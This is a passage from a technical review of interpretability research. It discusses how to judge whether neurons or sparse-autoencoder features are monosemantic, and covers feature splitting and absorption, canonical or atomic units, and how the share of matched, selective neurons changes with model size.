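Finally, a broad concept should have a description shorter than a list of its members. Naming one word from a vocabulary of 1,024 takes 10 bits if every word is equally likely. Listing 20 mammals therefore takes 200 bits, while "mammal" takes 10, and even "mammal except whales, bats and seals" takes only 60 if "except" and "and" count as words. A list of two members takes only 20 bits, so a description can save very little, and the test works only for units that researchers have tried on many kinds of input.

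The length of a concept's description also depends on the vocabulary. Anyone can coin a word for "cat face or car front", and some real concepts have no word. For example, Inception v1 has a family of neurons that respond to fine detail on one side of an image patch and smooth, blurred areas on the other. Olah and colleagues think these neurons help the network find the edges of objects, especially against an out-of-focus background. Detecting this contrast is a single, sensible job, but it takes far more words to describe than "cat face or car front".

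### The word "bank" or its meanings

These tests matter for language models because a neuron that responds to "bank" in the senses of both riverbank and lender is responding to two meanings but only one spelling. Ait Hou and Hwa argue that researchers often mistake a neuron's response to a single spelling for a response to several meanings. They compared the neurons active at a chosen word in pairs of sentences that used either the same word in different senses or different words with the same meaning. In all nine models they tested, which had between 110 million and 70 billion parameters, the active neurons overlapped more when the sentences shared a word than when they shared a meaning.

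A neuron that responds to both senses of "bank" can be called specialised if its concept is broadened afterwards to "the word 'bank'", so the researchers looked for independent evidence. They identified neurons that responded consistently to one word and much less to others, without using any information about the word's senses. In GPT-2, 67.3% of these neurons responded about equally to both senses of their word, and only 0.1% clearly preferred one. Neurons selected this way could have turned out to prefer one sense, so the result is better evidence of specialisation for a word than a label chosen to fit a neuron's responses.

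When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected a standard polysemanticity score for word form, only between 6.5% and 10.4% of the neurons it had flagged no longer counted as polysemantic. They call this a conservative lower bound because they looked at only the 50 best word detectors for each word.

Ait Hou and Hwa also apply the idea to a learned feature in GPT-2, which seems to me a poor fit. The feature's automatic label is "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale", but it fires on 47.5% of all inputs. It responds with similar strength to both senses of 232 ambiguous words, including "foot", "church", "kick" and "dance". They reasonably reject the label and conclude that the feature encodes word form, but these words don't share a form. "Word form" is nearly as loose a description here as the label it replaced, because a feature that responded to something unrelated to either form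 or meaning, such as a word's position in the sentence, could give the same result.

### What makes something one concept?

Some of the disagreement comes from people using the same word for different properties. In *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a paper for ICML's *Philosophy Meets Machine Learning* (2026) workshop, Kola Ayonrinde and Raphaël Millière identify five criteria that researchers use. Suppose a neuron fires for cats and dogs and for nothing else. It could pass some of them and fail others:

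| Criterion | Does the neuron pass? |
|---|---|
| It fires on a coherent set of inputs | Yes, for anyone who thinks cats and dogs belong together |
| It reliably detects a particular concept | Not "mammal", because it misses horses |
| It has a short description in ordinary language | Yes: "cats and dogs" |
| It plays a single causal role in the model's computation | Yes, if later layers use it in the same way for both |
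| It cannot be split into smaller components | No, if separate parts for cats and dogs can replace it |

Ayonrinde and Millière argue that some of the criteria provide evidence of monosemanticity without proving it, while others describe what makes a unit easy for people to understand. In their view, a unit needs to meet only two conditions to be monosemantic. It must correspond to a single variable that matters causally in the model's computation, and dividing it further must not improve the explanation at the chosen granularity.

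On this view, a short description is neither necessary nor sufficient for a unit to be monosemantic. A unit that counted the steps in an internal calculation might fire on unrelated texts, but it would still be monosemantic if the model used it as one variable. The neuron in Bricken and colleagues' small model would probably qualify too, since "A or B" is the only variable it provides. Some readers will reject the definition for that reason, but they would then have to say that the neuron has two meanings the model can't distinguish, which seems stranger if the aim is to describe the model's computation.

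The second condition is hard to apply because dividing a description nearly always improves its predictions a little. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes a method that sorts a neuron's triggers into groups, writes a description for each and revises them using the neuron's activations. These descriptions match the neuron's activity significantly better than descriptions written in a single pass. That might be because the neurons have several meanings, or only because more detailed descriptions are more accurate. For example, if a mammal neuron responds more to cats than to dogs, "cats, and less strongly dogs" predicts its activity better than "mammals" does. To apply the condition, researchers have to decide in advance how much improvement is enough to meet it.

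Zhang and Wang define monosemanticity relative to a set of concepts at a stated granularity. No two concepts in the set may share a unit. A neuron that responds to both cats and dogs fails if the set is "cat, dog, horse" but passes if it is "mammal, bird, fish". They also require each concept to have only one unit, a separate property they call non-redundancy. They say researchers can check the definition directly only when they know the true concepts, as with artificial data. For a real language model, the evidence from a test depends on the granularity, the texts, the model that writes the descriptions and the model that judges them.

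Fixing the set of concepts in advance prevents researchers from inventing one such as "cat face or car front" so that a particular neuron counts as specialised. But it doesn't determine which sets are reasonable, and someone could include that union from the start. It also works poorly for models that represent several levels of generality at once. If the set contains both "mammal" and "cat", every picture of a cat is an example of both, so even a neuron specialised for cats responds to two concepts.

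The definitions from Zhang and Wang and from Ayonrinde and Millière both leave the breadth of the concept to the researcher. They differ mainly over whether a feature must have a causal role. Zhang and Wang say that their conditions are necessary but not sufficient for using features in causal explanations. A feature that fired only for cats and had no effect on the model could therefore be monosemantic under their definition, but not under Ayonrinde and Millière's.

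Dravid and colleagues avoid choosing a definition of monosemanticity. They use stand-ins for it, such as asking GPT-5.4 whether a neuron's top images share a feature, and draw conclusions only about trends in large groups of neurons. Their instructions are lenient, accepting abstract concepts, textures and patterns that are hard to name, as long as the images share "a single unifying pattern". The proportion of neurons that the model judged monosemantic fell as they showed it more images per neuron, from 2 up to 50, as one would expect if a few images nearly always have something in common. But the gap between the two groups of neurons they compared stayed about the same. If the leniency affects both groups equally, it does little to distort the comparison, though it makes the verdict on any single neuron unreliable.

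More sceptical researchers doubt that a model's units should match human concepts at all. Even human languages divide the world differently. Russian has separate everyday words for light blue and dark blue, so a unit for what English speakers call "blue" would seem to a Russian speaker to cover two colours. The usual terminology can hide the possibility that a unit matches no human concept. Barez and colleagues, for example, use "feature" for any representation in a model that corresponds to a concept people can interpret, which leaves no obvious name for a representation that doesn't.

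There is some evidence that units match human concepts only loosely. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) compared units from three models with sets of human-defined meanings, and combinations of units consistently matched them much better than the best single unit did. The units might be fragments of human concepts, or they might follow the model's own distinctions, which together form something people recognise. In either case, a unit could fail every test against a list of human concepts and still do one job. The sceptics' position is harder to test than the others, because they can explain any failure by saying that the model has its own concept. Their position is testable only when someone describes that concept well enough to predict what the unit will do next.

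### What a claim of specialisation should state

Since the verdict depends on so many choices, a claim that a unit is specialised means little unless researchers state those choices, and they often don't. In 2026, Lin and Liu audited ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims. The papers repeatedly presented measures such as monosemanticity as support for those claims without saying what must be true for the measures to support them. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, so the result may not hold for the whole field.

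At a minimum, a report should name the concept, its granularity, what the researchers compared it with, the data and the test. This is how two of the units discussed so far would look:

| | JavaScript neuron in Pythia-6.9B | "Fastening" neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | Code in JavaScript | Things that fasten or link |
| Granularity | A single programming language | A shared function, whatever the object looks like |
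| Comparison set | Python, Java, Go, Ruby and PHP | None |
| Data | A public collection of labelled functions, different from the text used to find the neuron | The 20 images that excite the neuron most |
| Test | F1 of 0.98 after ranking functions by average activation | Whether captions of the same 20 images fit the label |

The first column supports a narrow claim and makes clear that nobody compared JavaScript with TypeScript. The second column shows why the fastening label is still a guess. Neither test measures what the unit does for the model. Dravid and colleagues found that ablating the whole group of neurons that includes the JavaScript neuron sharply reduced performance, but that doesn't establish what this one neuron contributes. A claim that it is "for" JavaScript in the causal sense would need its own entry, with the intervention, the replacement value and the effect on both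 JavaScript and other code.

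## Is there a finest level at which features stop splitting?

If a model's features stopped splitting at some finest level, researchers would not have to choose a concept's breadth themselves. They could enlarge an SAE's dictionary until the splitting stopped, then check whether a unit matches one of the resulting features. Researchers disagree about whether the splitting ever stops, and much of the disagreement is about how many features an SAE may use on each input.

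### From one base64 feature to three

Bricken and colleagues called this division "feature splitting". Their smallest SAE, with 512 features, had one feature for base64, which seemed to fire on every token of such text. The SAE with 4,096 features had three for base64. One fired mainly on letters and another on digits. The third was puzzling until they decoded the strings that activated it and found ordinary text. One token that strongly activated it, "ICAgICAg", decodes to six spaces. The SAE with 16,384 features had many more base64 features.

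The letter and digit features also differ in what they predict. The digit feature gives much less support to another digit as the next token, because two digits in a row would usually have been a single token. The split therefore reflects a real difference in how the model handles the text, but it also makes the verdict on a feature depend on the size of the dictionary. The base64 feature in the small dictionary is a good detector of base64, while the letter feature in the medium dictionary looks like a base64 feature with poor sensitivity unless someone tests it on letters alone.

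The smallest of the three dictionaries had a feature for "the" in mathematical prose, which promoted words such as "denominator". The largest had separate features for "the" in machine learning, which promoted "classifier", and in abstract algebra, which promoted "quotient". But some of the finer features combined parts of several coarser ones, so the splits don't form a tree.

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an idealised set of features that an SAE with an unlimited dictionary would find. Smaller dictionaries would then give a rougher summary of the same set. On this view, a finest level exists, and a broad feature is a group of narrower ones that the dictionary has not separated.

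### Why a sparsity penalty leaves gaps

Splitting is fairly harmless when a broad feature divides cleanly, but *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) showed that it often doesn't. A broad feature can survive in a larger dictionary but stop firing on particular cases, which the paper called feature absorption.

Suppose a model represents "starts with S" by a direction $s$ and the word "short" by a direction $w$, which are perpendicular and have length 1. Since "short" starts with S, its activation vector is $s + w$. An SAE with one broad feature and one narrow feature can rebuild this in two ways:

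| | Broad feature | Narrow feature | Penalty on "short" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No absorption | Fires and writes $s$ | Fires and writes $w$ | 2 |
| Absorption | Silent | Fires and writes $s + w$ | 1 |

Both ways rebuild the vector perfectly, and in both the broad feature fires as usual on "snake" or "sugar". They differ only in the penalty on the sum of the activations, which is lower if the broad feature doesn't fire on "short".

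Chanin and colleagues prove that every step towards absorption helps. Let $\delta$ be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1, $p_{11}$ the share of tokens that are "short", and $p_{10}$ the share that start with S but are not "short". The average penalty from the two features is

$$p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10}$$

which falls steadily as $\delta$ rises. Many SAEs keep every decoder direction at length 1, so the narrow feature would have to fire at 1.41 to write $s + w$. That makes the saving smaller, but 1.41 is still less than 2.

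Absorption can happen even when an SAE has room for every feature. Chanin and colleagues made artificial data from four known features and trained an SAE with room for exactly four. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one occurred only alongside another, the SAE absorbed the broader feature into the narrower one. Absorption can also be partial. After they let the broad feature's strength vary a little, the SAE's version of it fired at 0.22 in a typical case where it should have fired at 1. Anyone who ignores weak firings to avoid false alarms would count that as a miss.

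They found the same thing in real models. In one SAE trained on Gemma-2-2B, feature 6510 looks like a detector for tokens starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it doesn't fire on "short". Feature 1085 fires there instead, and on variants such as "SHORT". To find out whether feature 1085 had taken over the spelling information, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the first letter from the model's activations. Feature 1085's decoder direction was only about a fifth as close to the probe's direction as feature 6510's, but feature 1085 fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction.

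Ablation confirmed this. Ablating feature 1085 did far more damage to the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" than ablating any other feature. Ablating only what remained of feature 1085 after subtracting the part along the probe's direction had no significant effect.

Absorption can therefore mislead researchers about both features. The "starts with S" feature looks full of gaps, although the model treats "short" like any other word beginning with S. The "short" feature looks specialised judging by when it fires, but what it adds to the model's activations looks broader, because it carries spelling as well as meaning. Someone who ablated only the "starts with S" feature would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the first letter of "short".

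Chanin and colleagues detected absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds released by other groups. It was more common in larger SAEs and in those with fewer features active at once, which may partly explain why features in very large SAEs tend to be less sensitive. The measured rates are probably too low, because the method counts a case only if a single feature replaces the broad one and the broad one is completely inactive. In SAEs with more active features, the first-letter features missed fewer cases but gave more false alarms, and no SAE matched the linear probe.

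They don't regard ordinary splitting as a problem in the same way. One SAE, for example, had separate features for "L" and "l", and together they detected the letter much better than either did alone. A researcher can find and combine two such features, but it is much harder to guess that a detector for S has an exception for "short".

### Taking Einstein apart

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether there is a finest level. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (none of its units can be divided further). They tested completeness and atomicity with separate methods.

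The first method, SAE stitching, moves features between SAEs of different sizes. If adding a feature from a larger SAE to a smaller one reduces the smaller one's error, the feature carries information the smaller SAE had missed. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and the new feature should replace an old one instead. Testing every combination would take too long, so for SAEs trained on GPT-2 Small, Leask and colleagues treated a feature as new if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every decoder direction in the smaller SAE.

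One comparison covered eight sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with between 768 and 98,304 features. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of these fired on the phrase "make sure". On text that activated it, the smaller SAE's error rose by 0.59, compared with 0.29 for the larger SAE, so the smaller SAE was missing the phrase altogether rather than describing it coarsely. Error was still falling at the largest size, from 1.21 to 1.14 in the last doubling, so there was no sign that even the largest SAE had a complete set of features.

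Other features in the larger SAEs resembled two or more features in a smaller one, which suggested that the larger SAEs were combining concepts as well as dividing them. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six features, two of which fire for a blue square. A larger SAE can use nine features, one for each combination, so that only one fires for a blue square. The sparsity penalty favours the nine features, although "blue square" is not a more basic concept than "blue" or "square".

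To test whether features can be split further, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the first one's decoder directions. This "meta-SAE" expresses each of the 49,152 directions as a sum of, on average, four directions from a dictionary of 2,304. It splits a feature for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. It splits a feature for the Android operating system into parts for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

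Given only descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The test was fairly easy, because the four wrong answers were random features that were usually unrelated to the parts. The parts also resembled features from an ordinary SAE of similar size, and using that SAE's directions instead made the meta-SAE only slightly less accurate. The larger SAE's features therefore seem to be partly combinations of the smaller one's.

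But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variation in the decoder directions. An Einstein feature is therefore not just the sum of "scientist", "German" and the rest, and the unexplained part might be specific to Einstein. The "starts with E" component looks like a result of absorption, since the Einstein feature could have taken over "starts with E" just as the "short" feature took over "starts with S". If so, the feature is divisible because of how the SAE was trained, and the model may still have an indivisible representation of Einstein.

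Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist, and note that their study covered only two language models and no very large SAEs. They recommend choosing the dictionary size that suits the task.

Geometry also gives a reason to doubt that splitting always produces features that each match one concept. In a standard SAE, each feature fires on one side of a flat boundary, so the region where several features all fire can't have dents or holes. If a model's representations of terriers were surrounded by those of other dogs, no set of features could all fire on every other dog without also firing on the terriers. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* concludes that splitting can reduce polysemanticity but can't always remove it, especially when concepts form a hierarchy. This problem is probably rarer in a space with thousands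 of dimensions than in one with two or three.

### Several levels at once, or the cheapest one

One response is to stop looking for the right size and train several sizes together. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the features in a fixed order and require the first few to rebuild the activations without help from the rest. With nested dictionaries of sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$, the main part of the loss is

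$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} \left\lVert x - \hat{x}_{m_j} \right\rVert^2$$

where $\hat{x}_{m_j}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m_j$ features only.

Matryoshka SAEs remove much of the incentive for absorption. In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE with 300 features had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer fired on "Lily", because a separate feature for that name had taken over. If a Matryoshka SAE has the female feature in its smallest dictionary and the "Lily" feature only in a larger one, the female feature has to keep firing on "Lily", because the smallest dictionary would rebuild the word badly without it.

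On Gemma-2-2B, Bussmann and colleagues found much less absorption in Matryoshka SAEs than in ordinary SAEs, though reconstruction was slightly less accurate. The features were also better for detecting concepts and for removing them from the model. But the method doesn't reveal a natural level, because researchers choose the nested sizes or the distribution from which training draws them. It also doesn't prevent absorption between a broad and a narrow feature when the smallest group containing each is the same. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that the same useful features may not reappear when researchers repeat the training or change the sparsity.

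A second response is to choose the level that gives the shortest description. Ayonrinde and Pearce (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an SAE as a way to send activations and prefer the SAE whose messages are short and accurate. This counts against endless splitting, because naming a feature from a larger dictionary takes more information. An SAE with 1,024 equally common features that uses 40 on each input needs 400 bits to name them, or 10 bits each. With about a million equally common features, each name takes about 20 bits, so the larger SAE has to use fewer than 20 features per input to need fewer bits, not counting those that encode the features' strengths.

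Ayonrinde and Pearce tested which features describe handwritten digits most compactly. Features for sizeable line segments did better than features for whole memorised digits or tiny fragments. This is a sensible way to choose a level for someone who wants a compact description, and it makes precise the idea that a unit should be divided only if the explanation improves. But the best level depends on the data and on how accurate the description has to be. A network could also compute with units that don't give the shortest description of its activations.

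### The case for atoms

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that there is a fixed set of basic features after all, and that the instability of SAEs is compatible with it. They start from one postulate, that a model's representation of any input $x$ is exactly

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\, a_i$$

where the $a_i$ are the directions of $M$ atoms and the $z_i(x)$ are their strengths, which are never negative. At most $K$ atoms are active on any input, and the directions are different enough for the strengths to be recoverable from the total.

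Their uniqueness theorem applies when the inputs cover every combination of $K$ atoms, in sufficiently varied strengths. In that case, no other dictionary, however large, can describe all the inputs exactly using fewer than $K$ features per input. A dictionary with fewer than $M$ features must use at least $2K$ of them on some input. A dictionary with $M$ features that uses only $K$ per input must consist of the atoms themselves. This would rule out "blue square" as a basic feature, because a single direction can't describe both a strongly blue, faintly square thing and a faintly blue, strongly square one.

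The condition is hard to meet. "Short" never occurs without "starts with S", so at least one of the required combinations is impossible, and this is the situation that produces absorption. The theorem also concerns perfect descriptions, which no real SAE provides.

The recovery theorem is closer to practice. It covers SAEs that are too small to hold all the atoms and only approximate the data. If $p_i$ is the share of inputs on which atom $i$ is active, and $T(m)$ is the sum of these shares for all atoms except the $m$ most common, then an SAE with $m$ features recovers every atom with

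$$p_i \geq C \cdot T(m)$$

for some constant $C$. Larger SAEs should therefore keep the common atoms and add rarer ones. The SAE must use the true $K$ and come close to the lowest possible error, every atom must sometimes occur without any given other atom, and the strengths must vary over their whole range.

A third theorem drops the requirement that atoms can occur separately, so it covers families in which a child, such as "cat", never occurs without its parent, "pet". A large enough SAE with the right $K$ should then have one feature that fires for all pets and others that fire for each kind. This is compatible with the proof that absorption always lowers the training loss, because the two results assume different kinds of training. Chanin and colleagues analyse a penalty that falls with every reduction in activity. Peng and colleagues only cap the number of active features, so silencing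 a broad feature has no benefit if there is room for it under the cap. They also allow the child to be stronger than its parent, in which case a feature that represented both in a fixed proportion would often get the strengths wrong.

The third theorem leads to a surprising prediction. Suppose a family has a parent, "pet", and two children, "cat" and "dog", and consider how many features the SAE can spare for it:

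- With one feature, the SAE learns a blend that is mostly "pet" and fires for every pet.
- With two, it learns "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog", and nothing fires for all pets.
- With three, it can learn "pet", "cat" and "dog" separately.

The broad feature should therefore disappear in medium-sized SAEs and return in larger ones.

### Do features persist?

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into one vector for purposes such as search. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on about 90 million texts. They counted two features as the same if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and each feature could match only one feature in another SAE.

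About 70% of the features in the SAEs with 4,096 features had a match in every larger one. The share was lower for the other two sizes shown here. The last column gives the share that reappeared when they retrained the Gemini SAE at the same size from a different random start:

| Features in the SAE | In every larger SAE (Gemini) | In every larger SAE (Nemotron) | After retraining (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|
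| 512 | 59% | 51% | 92% |
| 4,096 | 73% | 69% | 87% |
| 32,768 | 48% | 39% | 54% |

In an SAE with 32,768 features, retraining alone loses nearly half of them, so splitting may not be the main reason features fail to persist at that size. This helps the theory in one way, but it also means that thousands of features depend on chance. The theory can accommodate them as rare atoms, or mixtures, that an SAE of that size isn't guaranteed to recover. Consistent with this, more common features were more likely to persist.

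The 70% figure is a weaker test of the theory than it looks, because the theorem doesn't predict a specific number, and a much lower figure would also have been compatible with it. For example, if the frequency of atoms falls with the square of their rank, the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered grows only with the square root of the dictionary's size. Simulated SAEs recovered far more atoms than the theorem guarantees, and Peng and colleagues hope to prove a stronger version.

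Comparing decoder directions also misses the failure that matters most for specialisation. A "starts with S" feature can fail to fire on many words that start with S and still write in the right direction whenever it does fire. Comparing when features fired instead lowered the share that persisted from the 4,096-feature SAE to 60% for Gemini and 66% for Nemotron. Even these lower shares are hard to reconcile with the idea that features simply become narrower in larger SAEs.

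A second test compared SAEs with 16,384 features, each trained on one of five collections of text. Between 26% and 59% of features had a match in an SAE trained on a different collection. For principal component analysis, a standard way to find the main directions in data, the share was at most 15% and usually close to zero. One collection contained the other four, so some of the higher figures may reflect shared texts, but chance or shared texts alone are unlikely to explain such a large difference between the two methods.

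### The feature that came back

In the third test, Peng and colleagues looked for broad features that disappear and return. They used hierarchies of known groups, such as words sorted by their first letter and then by their first two. For each group, they chose the best single feature using half the data and tested it on the other half. Average F1 at every level was highest in the SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 features, so the largest SAEs had good features for both broad and narrow groups.

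For words beginning with "a", the broad feature followed the predicted path. These are the shares of words on which the best "a" feature fired:

| Features in the SAE | "ah…" | "ab…" | "ap…" | "as…" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the SAE with 2,048 features, separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" fired on most of the missing words instead. Someone who studied only that SAE would conclude that the "a" feature was a poor detector, or that it actually detected "ah".

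But the SAEs also differed in how many features they could use on each text. The limit was 32 for the SAEs with 512 and 2,048 features, and 128 for the one with 131,072. When Peng and colleagues raised the limit to 128 for the smaller SAEs, the dip disappeared. They conclude that splitting may mostly result from too tight a limit on active features. This weakens the evidence that larger dictionaries bring lost features back. None of their SAEs combined the largest size with a limit of 32, so the results don't show whether size alone is enough. The persistence result holds up better under the higher limit. With 128 active features, 59% of the Gemini features and 64% of the Nemotron features in the SAE with 4,096 still had a match in every larger SAE.

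A feature for "transform" shows how one feature can separate into more specific ones. In the Gemini SAE with 4,096 features, it fires on text about mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the *Transformers* films. It also fires on a question about "autobots", which are robots from the films. The question doesn't contain the word "transform", so spelling alone can't explain the activation. The feature is polysemantic by most of the usual tests. Peng and colleagues rewrote its decoder direction as a sum of directions from the SAE with 131,072 features. The sum included directions for the word "transform", change in general, the film franchise, electrical transformers and combinations of geometric transformations. The question about autobots activated the franchise feature at 0.24 and the electrical transformer feature at only 0.03.

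On this account, the polysemantic feature is a "molecule" that a small SAE learns because its parts tend to occur together. The analogy describes the feature's direction better than it describes when the feature activates. Many texts that activate the "change" feature in the large SAE don't activate the "transform" feature in the small one, even though "change" is one of the parts of "transform".

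The 131,072 features are also only stand-ins for atoms. When Peng and colleagues describe a small SAE's feature as a mixture and a large SAE's feature as pure, the second part is true by definition, because they chose the large SAE's features as the units of measurement. Better evidence comes from comparing related features with one another. The directions for different "a" prefixes had a typical cosine similarity of 0.14 in the SAE with 32,768 features and 0.01 in the largest, as one would expect if the narrow features had stopped carrying the broad one. (The limit on active features doubled between these two sizes as well.)

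Some features in the largest SAE look as though they could split again. Peng and colleagues extracted 114,762 pairs of broader and narrower features from it, including a chain from "Food" to "Potatoes" to "Hash browns / rösti". Other labels in the food hierarchy are "Gruyère / Emmental" and "Brie / Camembert". The model may represent the two foods in each label as a single concept, or a dictionary of a million features might separate them.

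It is also unclear whether the results carry over to the internal activations of language models, where Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested. An embedding model has to fit everything relevant about a text into one vector, while a language model's activations at each token also feed into the next steps of its computation. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the theory on the residual stream next.

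Even if the theory is right, the atoms would vary in breadth. "Food" and "Potatoes" could both be atoms, just as "pet" and "cat" are in the example. Researchers would have a fixed list of concepts of different breadths instead of a finest level. To decide whether a neuron that fires for cats and dogs is specialised, they would check whether the list contains "pet", "mammal" or another concept that covers both.

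## How many units are specialised, and does the share change with model size?

The share of units counted as specialised varies widely, mostly because researchers use different tests. In one layer of AlexNet, about two thirds of the units passed one test and under 1% passed another. In GPT-2 Small, about a tenth of the attention heads were candidates for having a single role. A single share is therefore weak evidence about a model. Comparing shares across models of different sizes is more informative, provided that the same test works equally well at every size.

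### The GPT-2 survey

The best-known count comes from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), the OpenAI study that introduced automated interpretability. According to *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, GPT-4's short descriptions explained more than half of the variance in activity for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, or 1.7%. Only 0.33% of neurons scored 0.8 or higher. If the score is a correlation, that is a stricter standard, because explaining half the variance takes a score of about 0.71.

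The other 98% of neurons are not necessarily polysemantic. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did, and that scores rose with the ability of the model writing the descriptions, so a stronger model would probably describe more of the same neurons well.

A stricter test would lower the count. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) treated each description as a claim that the neuron fires on all text about the concept and on nothing else. Even GPT-4's highest-confidence descriptions had high error rates. The researchers also tested whether the neurons carried the concept causally and found little or no effect.

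The survey also doesn't establish whether the share of specialised neurons changes with model size. OpenAI's method worked worse on larger models, possibly because their later layers are harder to explain. Larger models might have a smaller share of specialised neurons, or their neurons might respond to concepts that GPT-4 failed to recognise. Later work did not settle the question. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, cites one study in which reducing monosemanticity improved performance and another in which monosemanticity rose with a model's capacity.

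### Matching neurons across models

Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023), in *Rosetta Neurons*, counted neurons without describing them. They called a neuron a "Rosetta Neuron" if it had a counterpart in an independently trained model, and they found such neurons in image models with different designs and training goals. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting points. They found that 1–5% of neurons consistently fired on the same inputs as a neuron in another model, and that these neurons usually had a clear interpretation.

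The 2026 study matches the neurons of two language models in three steps:

1. Run both models on the same 10 million or so tokens of text. The models may divide the text into tokens differently, so the researchers line up the activations using the boundaries that both share.
2. Calculate the correlation between the activity of every neuron in one model and every neuron in the other.
3. Keep a pair only if each neuron is the other's best match.

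The rule sets no minimum correlation, so a match can be weak if neither neuron has a better partner.

Dravid and colleagues applied this to pairs of similar-sized models from four families (Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5), with between about 100 million and 30 billion parameters. They also matched image generators with image-recognition models of up to 5 billion parameters. In both cases, the number of matched neurons $R$ grew as a power of the total number of neurons $N$:

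$$R = cN^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha \approx 0.5 \text{ to } 0.7$$

With an exponent of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many matched neurons ($10^{0.6} \approx 4$), so their share falls to about 40% of what it was. The language models ranged from about 40,000 to 2 million neurons. Over that fiftyfold increase, the same exponent gives about ten times as many matched neurons and cuts their share to about a fifth.

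Larger models often differ from smaller ones in training as well as size, so Dravid and colleagues also compared pairs of Pythia models that were trained on the same amount of the same data and differed only in their random seed.

| Parameters | Neurons | Matched before training | Matched after training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 3,072 | 51 | 517 | 16.8% |
| 31 million | 6,144 | 101 | 778 | 12.7% |
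| 70 million | 12,288 | 143 | 1,535 | 12.5% |
| 160 million | 36,864 | 97 | 3,156 | 8.6% |
| 410 million | 98,304 | 106 | 5,178 | 5.3% |

The exponent after training was 0.68. Untrained networks had few matches, and the number didn't grow steadily with size, so having more candidates doesn't explain the trend. In another control, the researchers shuffled one trained model's activations so that they no longer lined up with the other's. Only about 20 to 100 matches remained, and this number didn't grow steadily with size either.

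The pattern takes time to appear. After 1,000 training steps, the two largest Pythia models had 9,770 matches, nearly twice their final number. The exponent across the five sizes was then 1.11, which means larger models tended to have a larger share of matched neurons. The exponent settled at about 0.69 after roughly 50 billion tokens. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that shared neurons mostly stayed shared between steps 100,000 and 300,000, so the large changes may be confined to early training.

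The DINOv3 family of image models showed no clear trend with model size, unlike its predecessor, DINOv2. DINOv3's training adds a constraint that keeps its intermediate activations similar to those from earlier in training. Dravid and colleagues suspect that this constraint changes how functions are distributed across neurons.

### A cleaner minority

The matched neurons also become more selective in larger models. For language models, Dravid and colleagues used kurtosis to measure how strongly each neuron's output concentrates on a few tokens. Average kurtosis rose with model size for matched neurons but stayed low for unmatched ones. For image models, the proportion of neurons that GPT-5.4 labelled monosemantic rose with size for matched neurons and fell for unmatched ones. Dravid and colleagues call this widening gap the Neuron Polarization Effect.

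A third measure, the kurtosis of the input to the neuron's nonlinear function, showed the same pattern in both kinds of model, but it is less independent of the matching than the other two. Rare, extreme activations strongly affect a correlation, so the matching may favour neurons with occasional large spikes, and these neurons also tend to have high kurtosis. That could explain why matched neurons score higher, but not why the gap grows.

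A minority of neurons can become more selective without the whole model becoming more specialised. Suppose 10% of a small model's neurons are matched, and a judge considers 60% of those and 30% of the rest monosemantic. The overall share is 33%. In a larger model, only 4% are matched, and the rates are 80% and 25%. The overall share falls to 27%, even though the rate among matched neurons is higher. With other numbers, the overall share could stay the same. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* reports that experiments with people found no effect of scale on the interpretability of nine image models. This is compatible with polarisation if the two trends roughly cancel out.

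The kinds of text that activate matched neurons also change with model size. Dravid and colleagues took the 20 passages that activated each neuron most and sorted them into code, maths, formal or scientific text, general prose and conversation. They then divided each category's share of these passages by its share of the dataset. As the models grew, code and maths became more overrepresented, while prose and conversation declined. Random samples of unmatched neurons showed no such shift. All the Pythia models were trained on the same mixture of text, so the larger ones hadn't been trained on more code.

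"Maths" here means a single collection of exercises, which made up about 3% of the tokens. Research papers from arXiv counted as formal text. So some of the "maths" neurons could be responding to the format of the exercises rather than to maths. The categories are also too broad to show whether each neuron responds to a narrower concept than its counterpart in a smaller model.

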